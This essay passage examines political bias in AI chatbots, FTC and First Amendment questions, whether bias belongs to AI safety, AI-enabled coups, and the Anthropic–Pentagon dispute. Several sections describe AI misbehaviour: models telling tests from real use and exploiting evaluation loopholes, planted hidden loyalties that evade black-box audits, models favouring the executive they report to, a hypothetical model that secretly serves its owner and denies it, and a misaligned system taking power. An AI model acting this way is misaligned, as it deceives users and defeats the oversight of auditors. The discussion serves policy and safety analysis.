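Yet Sayyed, one of the proposal's most detailed critics, accepts that undisclosed steering is a consumer problem. There are better examples than the ones the FTC chose, such as Google's hidden instruction about gender and ethnicity in pictures and the line in Grok's system prompt that shielded Elon Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. The Grok case fits the theory especially well, because xAI markets Grok as truth-seeking and the hidden aim had nothing to do with what users wanted. Users could read the prompt, but few do, and under the FTC's own standard a disclosure doesn't count if most consumers would miss it.

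Nearly all of the proposal's examples concern aims associated with the left, such as equity and avoiding unequal outcomes for different groups. A footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from what she asked for. The FTC may have good reasons to treat safety limits differently, but those reasons don't follow from the law on deception. It also concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

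### Is AI output protected speech?

If a model's answers are speech under the First Amendment, the government can do much less about their politics. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they are. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that they are, citing decisions about other media. The Court has protected video games, whose content also varies with what the user does, and a federal court in New York has protected a search engine's choice of results. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated a curated feed as the platform's own expression and said the government may not "un-bias" it. Choosing a model's training data and which answers to reward seems to involve similar editorial judgements. Users also have a right to receive information, whatever its source.

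The comparison with an anthology is weak in one respect, because an editor picks each item, or at least writes the rule for picking it, whereas nobody at an AI company chose most of what its model writes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She thought it would be an open question whether a human being had made an expressive choice if a platform left removal decisions to a language model. By that reasoning, deliberate steering, which the FTC's proposal targets, would have a stronger claim to protection than an accidental lean, because someone intended it.

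Constitutional protection would not shield a company that lied about its product, since fraud is not protected speech, but it would limit what the government could make the company say as a remedy. Supreme Court precedent generally allows the government to make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A company's system prompt may qualify because the text already exists and its wording isn't in dispute. This standard would not cover a forced announcement that the company puts ideology ahead of accuracy, because the company disputes that claim.

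The three groups therefore suggest factual disclosures instead, including standard summaries of each model and published system prompts. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about the prompts. They don't think tests of a model's performance are reliable enough yet to be compulsory. Publishing prompts would have exposed the instruction that protected Musk, but it would reveal little about a slant that a company had trained into the model.

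### Have companies changed their models?

There is some evidence that companies now pay more attention to political balance, but little that federal pressure changed their models. Anthropic had reported results from political bias tests for each new model since February 2025, before Trump's order. The order may have prompted later publications, since OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, three months after the order, and Anthropic published an expanded version of its test in November. OpenAI measured less bias in GPT-5 than in older models, but released GPT-5 two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have shaped much of its training. Both companies also had commercial reasons to improve, since about half their potential American customers are on the right.

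If the pressure changed the models, it did not remove their leftward lean. When The Washington Post ran its test in June 2026, eleven months after the order and three months after the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing rules, most of the chatbots still gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones. A smaller effect would be hard to detect from outside, but researchers could look for one by comparing the version of a model that a company sells to agencies with the version it sells to everyone else, or by tracking how successive versions answer questions on the subjects the order names, such as systemic racism.

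### Does federal pressure amount to censorship by proxy?

The purchasing rules do not closely match censorship by proxy, in which a government gets a company to suppress speech for it. A company can still sell any model to other customers, whereas the Chinese rules cover every chatbot offered to the public. Trump's appeal to "all American companies" was an attempt at persuasion, which American courts distinguish from coercion. It would look more like coercion if officials withheld contracts from companies because of the answers their chatbots gave to the public.

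The FTC's proposal comes closer, because the agency can investigate and sue the companies it addresses. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, which concerned Rhode Island's lists of objectionable books, to argue that a vague standard makes companies avoid more speech than the agency could lawfully forbid. A company unsure whether an answer about historical injustice counts as "steering" may find it safest to tone the answer down. The comparison is somewhat weakened because a company could keep a slant by disclosing it, an option the Rhode Island booksellers did not have.

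Nobody has shown that a company removed or softened an answer because of the FTC, and the agency has neither adopted the proposal nor named a target. The emails that Facebook's staff exchanged in July 2021 are much better evidence against the Biden administration than its officials' complaints alone, because they link the pressure to the company's decisions. If similar messages showed that an AI company had changed its model's answers on race or climate to avoid an investigation, the case against the Trump administration would be at least as strong.

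## Whether political bias is a question of AI safety

The federal rules treat a slanted model as a poor purchase or a deceptive product. Some critics think this understates the problem, because they consider political slant the main danger of AI. Many people who work on AI safety reply that slant is a separate subject from theirs. The two groups disagree partly about what "safety" means.

### A narrow meaning and a broad one

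In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from misaligned systems, which pursue aims or behave in ways that their developers did not intend. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes the underlying fear that AI systems will surpass human reasoning and that people will no longer understand what the systems are doing. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly defines a safe system as one that avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" even when its goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, but it sets no minimum level of harm. The word "unintended" excludes harm that a system does because someone told it to.

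In the broad sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from AI by any route, including misuse. The most authoritative source for this meaning is the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by governments. Its 2026 edition defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By that definition, a company that secretly trained its model to favour one political party could create a safety problem even if the model did exactly what the company wanted.

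The report's scope is narrower than its definition. The 2025 edition covered bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but it kept chapters on manipulation and on threats to human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form and act on their own beliefs. A campaign that used AI to manipulate voters would therefore fall within its scope, while a chatbot's mild preference for a higher minimum wage probably would not.

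*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a wider definition than either of these, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. This would include work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The paper focuses more on which concept would be most useful than on how people use the term, and it argues that a wide one shows how these neglected topics connect to the field's central ones. However, a term that covers everything from a slanted essay to human extinction does not help researchers decide which harms to work on first.

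### How one word came to cover speech rules and catastrophe

Social media companies call their moderation work "trust and safety". When similar companies released chatbots, they had similar concerns, and used post-training to keep the chatbots from writing hate speech or helping criminals. Researchers who feared a catastrophe were using the same methods to make models honest and obedient, and called this work alignment.

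In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, which defined alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. He feared that companies would use alignment methods to make very cautious, inoffensive chatbots, and that people who disliked the chatbots would turn against alignment itself.

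One reader commented that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Another wrote that Stability AI's image generator seemed to perform worse after the company retrained it on pictures without sexual content, apparently because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. The commenter said some users then decided to train their own models, but the evidence for this was weak. The commenter knew of one computer bought for the purpose and had heard rumours of another.

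Governments have tried to separate political bias from AI safety. The declaration signed at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, mentioned fairness, privacy and human rights, but associated "safety" with misuse, cybersecurity and loss of control. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

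### Andreessen's parallel with social media

The investor Marc Andreessen thinks political bias and AI safety belong together because the same people are behind both. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone used the term "AI safety", and that a newer group worried about hate speech and misinformation used "AI alignment". He was wrong about the labels, because Christiano had used "alignment" six months earlier for work on preventing human extinction. But he was right that many people had come to associate the word with speech rules.

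He concedes that every society forbids some content, such as child pornography, so any service that carries or produces speech will have some restrictions. But once a company has a system for restricting content, he argues, officials and activists will press it to restrict more and more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He adds that the supporters of alignment, like the supporters of moderation, come mostly from America's "coastal elites", and that most people don't share their ideology.

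Marc Andreessen considers the fight over AI much more important than the one over social media because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He seems to mean that people will learn, work and deal with institutions through AI systems, so whoever sets the limits of those systems will limit everything done through them. A few months later he published a manifesto with a list of enemies. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), the list included both "existential risk" and "trust and safety".

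The history of moderation does not support the claim that restrictions inevitably expand. Facebook dropped its rule on the origin of COVID-19 within months, and both Musk and Zuckerberg later loosened their platforms' rules. Restrictions seem to expand or contract depending on who owns the platform and who governs the country, which is also worrying.

The essay's claim that the people who fear AI are the same people who want speech codes is also doubtful. The writer Alan Jacobs disputes it in his notes on the essay, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that AI could kill everyone but who, Jacobs writes, "ain't exactly woke".

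The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel replied in 2023 that Andreessen had confused content policy with loss of control. A content policy determines what a system may say, and the company can change it whenever it likes. Loss of control means that the company can no longer change what the system does. A firm could abolish all its speech rules and still have a model that deceived its engineers. Evidence of overreach by moderators is therefore irrelevant to whether a machine could escape human control.

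Andreessen rejects that possibility on other grounds. He calls it a "category error" to think that AI could want to kill people, because AI is mathematics and code, with no evolutionary history of fighting to survive. It will not come alive, he writes, "any more than your toaster will". But a system doesn't have to be alive to behave in ways its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A malfunction could also do more damage if AI becomes the control layer for everything in the world, as Andreessen expects.

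### Sacks and the Orwellian risk

David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, made the most direct claim about priorities in November 2025, in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast episode from Andreessen's investment firm. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him as saying that "woke AI" is too weak a term. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that lies, distorts answers and "rewrites history in real time" for political purposes. He cited Gemini's historical images as an early sign and said that they "were not an accident", according to Analytics Insight. Google attributed the images to a badly tuned feature.

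By May 2026 his emphasis had changed. Benzinga reports that on a Politico podcast he named government surveillance as the most credible AI risk, ahead of a rogue superintelligence. He described a totalitarian state that uses AI to monitor citizens, control information and suppress dissent.

Orwell's *1984* depicts both the rewriting of history and surveillance, but only the first would require an AI model that gives slanted answers. A government could use a perfectly even-handed model to transcribe phone calls and flag everyone who criticised the president. Sacks's 2026 argument is therefore about who controls AI, and it would hold even if the models had no political bias.

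His remedy, competition, also works better against biased information than against government surveillance. Fortune (2025) reports that in August 2025 he welcomed the competition between several companies with strong models because it spreads power and prevents an "Orwellian" outcome in which one model or faction dominates. Competition helps someone who wants a second opinion on history. But a government that wants to watch its citizens needs only one willing supplier, which is easier to find when there are more companies to ask.

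### Safety researchers who study political control

Some safety researchers agree with Sacks that people could use AI to dominate others, and they consider this risk part of their field. *PowerBench* (2026) lists several of them, including Davidson and colleagues (2025), who describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body named concentration of power as a risk of AI. Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power, and OpenAI's prohibit helping to erode civic participation.

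*PowerBench* tests how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality, on whether the user is a person or an AI agent, on the language of the request, and on whom the request would affect. It therefore tests for political bias that matters to safety. A model that helped one government's officials sideline a court but refused another's would be biased, and would give the first government a dangerous advantage. The paper cites Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who found that eight models favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote to them in Mandarin. Even models developed in the United States showed this shift.

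These researchers share fewer concerns with the conservative critics than this might suggest. They care about who could use AI to rule over others, and a chatbot's opinion of the death penalty matters to them only if it affects that.

### The case for keeping the subjects apart

Christiano and others who want to separate political bias from AI safety can support their view with four claims:

1. A slanted model that obeys its makers is not misaligned.
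2. Competition and disclosure can deal with slant, but preventing loss of control requires technical research.
3. Slanted answers do limited, reversible harm, while losing control of AI could be an irreversible catastrophe.
4. Treating the two as one subject would make AI safety a partisan cause.

Christiano argues that if researchers solved alignment, each developer could decide whether its system commented on current politics, and customers could choose among the systems. On this view, alignment gives developers control over their systems, and customers, regulators and legislators should decide how developers use that control.

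But this covers only deliberate slant, and most of the political lean in today's models appears to be unplanned. A model that leans left against its makers' instructions is misaligned, if only mildly. Christiano's own examples of misalignment in 2022 included invented facts and offensive remarks that a company would have preferred to avoid, and an unwanted political lean is the same kind of failure. The claim about obedience therefore places Musk's deliberate changes to Grok outside alignment and an accidental lean in ChatGPT within it, although most critics would consider deliberate steering worse.

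Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's politics can use another chatbot, and customers can allow for a slant that a company discloses. Neither remedy would help against a system that had escaped human control. Competition could even make that danger worse, because companies racing each other have a reason to cut precautions.

Competition has not yet produced much political variety, since nearly all the models lean left on American questions. A company also can't disclose a slant it has not found. Finding a slant and removing it without making the model worse in other ways takes the kind of technical research that safety researchers do.

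Christiano put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% to 20%. With about 8 billion people alive, even the lower figure implies an expected loss of 800 million lives. By comparison, chatbots that openly campaigned might switch 750,000 votes out of 100 million. The known cases of slant, such as Gemini's pictures and the line in Grok's prompt that protected Musk, were also easy to reverse.

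This calculation depends almost entirely on the first number, which Christiano stated without argument in that post. Andreessen thinks the probability is close to zero. If he is right, even a small harm from slanted answers is the larger problem.

The comparison is also unfair because it sets the worst result of losing control against a typical result of political slant. A typical alignment failure, such as a chatbot making up a reference, is no more serious than a slanted answer. The worst result of political control could also be permanent. *PowerBench* cites MacAskill and Assadi (2026) on how distributions of power can become locked in because those who hold power shape the institutions that preserve it. A reader of Christiano's post suggested that, on some ethical views, such a concentration of power could be worse than extinction. Christiano replied that he had little sympathy for this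 position and that anyone who held it should argue for it directly.

If people come to see AI safety as a campaign about what chatbots may say, half the public may reject it, including its warnings about catastrophe. Christiano advised saying clearly that alignment researchers take no position on rules about what chatbots may say. A commenter responding to a reply to his post went further, saying that the technology enthusiasts who build AI see many people who work on its present harms as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", and that researchers worried about extinction should keep their distance.

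In the reply, the computer scientist Stephen Casper took the opposite view. He agreed that inoffensive chatbots could cause a backlash, but thought safety researchers had lost far more support by dismissing people who work on bias, unemployment and other current problems. He argued that those people should be allies, and that laws and audits designed for present harms could later help against larger ones.

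Neither side offers much evidence. Christiano was making a prediction, and Casper relied partly on his own conversations with people who felt dismissed. Separating the subjects has not kept safety out of partisan politics, since Andreessen attacked both at once. In any case, the claim about partisanship is a reason for researchers to present their work carefully, but it can't show that the subjects are different.

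### The case for overlap

"Alignment with what?" Andreessen asks. "Human values. Whose human values?" He means it as an accusation, but it is a good question, and the standard definitions do not answer it. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Under this definition, a model that a company trains to help a government's censors is aligned with its developer but misaligned with many of its users.

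Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI serves its designer. This makes the technical problem clearer, but it is also a decision about who should be in charge. Christiano could answer that a method for making AI obey can serve anyone, as a printing press can. In reply to a comment on his post, he argued that any realistic technique for making AI pursue the values of humanity as a whole would also make it possible to pursue the values of a smaller group. If he is right, political institutions will have to decide whose values AI should serve, because no technical design can settle that. This is a fair division of labour, but it means that somebody has to answer Andreessen's question before an aligned system is a good thing.

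The post-training methods that make a model refuse to help with a chemical weapon can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) states this worry in its title.

Alignment training also seems to have the same weakness whether it is used for political neutrality or for safety. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined one family of models before and after this training. The internal patterns that represent partisan differences were still fully present afterwards, but training had cut their link to the model's answers. The paper compares this with research on toxic language and safety, in which training also changed a thin layer of behaviour and left the underlying abilities intact. In safety training, much of the effect is in the first few tokens of an answer. A person who found a way round that layer could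 get partisan answers from a model that normally sounds neutral, just as people already get dangerous instructions from models trained to refuse them.

A model has to represent the differences between Democrats and Republicans in order to explain them, so their presence inside the model is not a fault. Political bias and AI safety can also share a method without being the same problem, so this result is a better argument for sharing research than for merging the two fields.

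Sacks complains of AI that lies for political reasons. Christiano wrote that he was particularly interested in training models to be honest, and he listed "not doubling down on lies" as a use of alignment that should be uncontroversial. A method that reliably made a model's answers match its evidence would satisfy both of them on questions of fact, but it would not determine how the model should answer moral questions such as those about abortion.

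**Detection.** Suppose that a model gives slanted advice in only one conversation in 100,000, when it recognises a particular kind of user. Auditors who hold 1,000 random conversations with it have a chance of about 1% of seeing the behaviour even once:

1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 0.01

Auditors would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of detecting a hidden aim, and even that may not be enough if the model can tell when someone is testing it. This number is the same whether an owner planted the aim or the model acquired it by accident in training. In both cases, auditors would want a way to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

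If an owner planted the aim, at least one person knows about it, and messages, training data or a whistleblower may expose it. But the owner would try to obstruct the auditors, so they would need legal powers as well as technical skill. If the aim arose by accident, there is no such evidence, but the company has good reason to help the auditors find the problem.

The better researchers become at making AI follow instructions, the more power they give to whoever gives the instructions. One reader of Christiano's post wrote that AI developers did not share his values, so an AI aligned with them definitely would not do what he wanted, while an unaligned one might. He concluded that "AI Developer Alignment" had to be solved first. Someone replied that people with different values can still make products he likes, and that most markets work this way.

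Another reader doubted that the market would help, because a handful of developers with little power over prices might still give their systems the same ideology, which no law forbids. Their cultural power would then be far more concentrated than that of universities, newspapers or social media. Christiano thought this would probably be illegal if a company put its own preferences ahead of its customers', and would make the company an obvious political target. He expected it to happen mainly if the dominant side in a wider political conflict pushed for it. Most leading models have since come to lean the same way without any known agreement between the companies, which neither he nor the reader predicted.

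Christiano's broader answer was that someone who fears what his opponents will do with AI should oppose the development of AI, rather than hope that nobody can control it. This seems right, because an uncontrollable system would not protect anyone from a tyrant and would bring dangers of its own. But it also means alignment is safe only if someone limits what the people in charge can order, so researchers who succeed at alignment can't leave the problem of political control to others.

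### Four test cases

We can test the definitions on two real incidents, a common legal situation, and an invented model. In the invented case, the owner of an AI company secretly has two engineers train its model to protect his interests. The model behaves normally with the public and the company's testers. But when an official uses it to draft rules for the industry, it quietly favours the owner, and it denies this if she asks.

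| Case | Did the developer intend the behaviour? | Narrow: severe harm from misaligned systems | Broad: severe harm by any route | Any harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's historical images | Google says no, Sacks says yes | No, because the harm was not severe | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | No, by xAI's account | Probably not, because the harm was limited | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes |
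| A model made to follow a censorship law | Yes | No, because it does what its developer intended | Yes, if suppressing information across a country is a severe harm | Yes, if suppressing information is a harm |
| A model secretly loyal to its owner | The owner did, but most of his company did not | Depends on whose intentions count | Yes, if people rely on it for important decisions | Yes |

Critics cite the two real incidents most often, but neither counts as a safety failure under the narrow or the broad definition. Both can still interest safety researchers as small examples of how a few lines of instructions can have results that apparently nobody wanted. An equally unexpected result could be very serious in a system that managed a hospital or a power grid. If Sacks is right that Google intended its images, then the Gemini case is an example of deliberate steering rather than an unintended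 result.

The censorship law shows that a model can be "aligned" without deserving praise. A Chinese company whose model refuses the questions on its official list has made the model do what the company intended. Whether this is a safety problem in the broad sense depends on whether suppression counts as severe harm. Chinese officials would probably say that the law prevents harm, so applying the broad definition to this case requires taking a political position first.

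The secretly loyal model is the hardest case for the narrow definition. If the owner's wishes count as the developer's intentions, the model is aligned, and the most dangerous of the four cases is not a matter of AI safety. If the two engineers had acted without the owner's knowledge, the same model would be misaligned, although it would treat the official the same way. "Tampering", which Bengio and colleagues use to mean secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour, is a better word for both versions. A definition of safety that depends on who gave the order is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous, and this is a good reason to prefer the broad definition.

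### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

A simple way to tell verbal disputes from substantive ones is to ban the word "safety" and see what people still disagree about. Two researchers might agree that Grok's posts were unintended, offensive and brief, and that a worse failure of the same sort is possible. If only one of them calls the episode a safety failure, they disagree only about a word. Whether a slanted but obedient model is "misaligned" is also only a question about a word, once they have said whose intentions they mean.

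Such disputes can still have practical results, because institutions use definitions to divide up work. When the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope, its experts stopped reviewing the evidence on bias. An institute that excludes freedom of speech from its remit will not test models for political slant, even if its staff would be good at it. But these are decisions about who should do the work, and a government could assign it to another body without changing anyone's view of the danger.

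Christiano and Andreessen would still disagree about extinction if the word "safety" were banned. Christiano puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10% or more, while Andreessen thinks the idea rests on a mistake about what machines are. Sacks and Google disagree about what Google's staff intended, which internal records could settle. Christiano and Casper disagree about what would turn the public against AI safety, and researchers could test that by surveying people who have been given different descriptions of the field.

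Some of the disagreement is about values rather than words or facts. Two people could agree on the probabilities of extinction and of a permanent dictatorship but disagree about which is worse. Andreessen and Sacks could also accept all of Christiano's account of alignment and still oppose particular speech rules, because the rules conflict with their view of what people should be free to read.

The most important factual question for the critics' claim is whether a few people could use AI to gain political control and then keep it. If elections, courts or competitors could always remove them, slanted AI would be a serious but ordinary political problem, and loss of control over AI would deserve priority even at a fairly low probability. If they could make their position permanent, the argument from reversibility would fail, and political control would rank with loss of control over AI among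 the worst possible outcomes.

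## Control of advanced AI by a few companies, owners or officials

The fifth premise, that a few firms control AI and outsiders cannot easily check them, does not depend on anyone's politics. The concern is concentration of control, meaning that a few people can direct powerful AI without effective checks by others, whether those people are progressive engineers, a conservative owner or officials of either party.

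### From carrying speech to doing work

A social media company can hide or promote posts, but other people still have to act on what they read. AI systems increasingly take actions themselves, such as writing software, screening job applicants and helping to draft regulations. Whoever directs these systems can therefore influence what institutions do as well as what the public hears.

Many institutions may also depend on the same model. A customer whose bank treats her unfairly can try another bank, but that won't help if both use the same model to assess applications. A hidden change to a widely used model could affect banks, newspapers and government offices on the same day, without anyone there having chosen it.

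AI could also weaken the check that employees provide on their leaders, because leaders would need them less. This is central to the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. The paper points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order, carry it out badly or report it. Company staff have similar power. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Their threat would have put much less pressure on the board if AI had been doing most of their work.

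Replacing accomplices with AI leaves fewer people who might stop a plot. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to 0.98^5, or about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another and plotters choose accomplices they trust.

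### Open and hidden loyalties

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to use AI to seize power are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies are at risk. They are writing about future systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. A leader could openly build an AI workforce that obeys him rather than the law. A company could secretly train its models to serve one person, then sell them to unsuspecting institutions. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power gradually.

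Some models already favour the person they work for without being told to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether an invented company should cut an investment. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, and the model was told that it reported to him, the board or an outside auditor. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor.

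That gap is small enough to be due to chance. A follow-up gave stronger evidence, because models that reported to the chief executive responded much more when the bonus was his (12.2 points) than when it was a colleague's (4.2 points). The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the main test, which were older and smaller than those companies' best, did not show the effect.

A deliberately hidden loyalty is harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied small models with a planted loyalty to a politician. Outside testing missed the loyalty when testers didn't know whom the model served, and usually missed it even when they did. Screening the training data did detect it.

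### Doubts about the coup argument

Even a leader with a brilliant plan needs police officers or soldiers to arrest a judge, and they can refuse. This makes an armed coup difficult until machines replace them too. It offers less protection against a leader who takes power by hacking his opponents or quietly rewriting rules, since the police may not realise there is anything to resist.

A plotter's opponents would also have AI. If several companies and parts of the government had systems of similar strength, none of them could easily use its own to overpower the others. The argument is therefore strongest if one group is far ahead, or if many institutions rely on models that share a hidden loyalty.

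Models might refuse to help with a coup, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have policies against some uses of this kind. But the people who train a model can train it to stop refusing. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter would have to rely on AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it under control, so an attempted coup could end with a misaligned system taking power for itself.

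None of this gives a probability. Davidson and colleagues show how a coup could happen, which justifies precautions but does not establish that political control is the greatest risk of AI.

### How few people are in control?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. At some firms, one or two people can outvote all other shareholders. According to the companies' 2025 filings, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Google's parent, Alphabet. Elon Musk controls xAI.

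OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to avoid control by a few people. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of that company's board. These arrangements give outsiders some protection, but the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman shows that a board may be unable to use its formal powers.

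Control is incomplete because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that training produced. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. That delay hardly matters for drafting letters or summarising documents, but it could matter a great deal in a contest over hacking or weapons, where the side with the newer system might win before the other caught up.

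### Spending on the 2026 elections

Technology companies and their investors also try to influence the politicians who regulate them, often through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms. Employees' donations were tiny by comparison.

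AI industry money funded rival political groups. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which wants more regulation. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing the New York candidate Alex Bores. Bores, whom Anthropic employees had supported, lost his primary in June. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

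In the general election, most of the industry's money in competitive races backed losing candidates, White reports. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost. Some might have lost anyway, since Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

The results are evidence that AI companies cannot simply buy an election, but weaker evidence that their spending gained them nothing. According to The Intercept, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races a week before the vote. Money spent on safe seats does not change who wins, but it may earn the winner's goodwill.

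### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the American government tested who controls a leading model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet be relied on to make decisions to kill.

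On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". The dispute was not about slanted answers, the subject of Trump's order on neutral AI. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and in early March he designated the company a risk under two laws.

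Two courts have reached different results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. The day after the designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

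On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2–1. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

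On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling against the wider ban remained in effect after the appeals court's decision (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

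### A check on government, or private control of it?

Anthropic's refusal looks like the kind of check that Davidson and colleagues fear losing, because a supplier declined to provide one of the tools a government would need to watch its whole population. Hegseth saw the refusal as an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His objection, that nobody elected Amodei and that his company's values should not bind an elected government, resembles the one conservatives make about content moderation.

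The evidence partly supports both views. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery, so its two limits were only contract terms. But it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, as the appeals court noted, and the department can't use an old version for ever. Michael said that Anthropic wanted officials to call for permission for any exception to a limit. If so, the company would have had a say in particular operations, although Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role beyond its usage policies.

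Hegseth's view is weak because the limits were in writing and the department could buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal is also a weak check, because a rival can supply what one company withholds. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes a CNBC report that Altman told OpenAI staff who might object to a military operation, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

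Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's decision, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That threatens checks on power more than the loss of one contract does. A government is entitled to choose its suppliers, but if it can also punish those that openly refuse its demands, control over the leading models passes from a few executives to a few officials.

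Michael also argued that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this was a poor reason to single out Anthropic. The general worry is still reasonable, because a buyer's tests can miss a hidden aim. This problem affects everyone who relies on a model, and the proposed remedies differ greatly in how likely they are to solve it.

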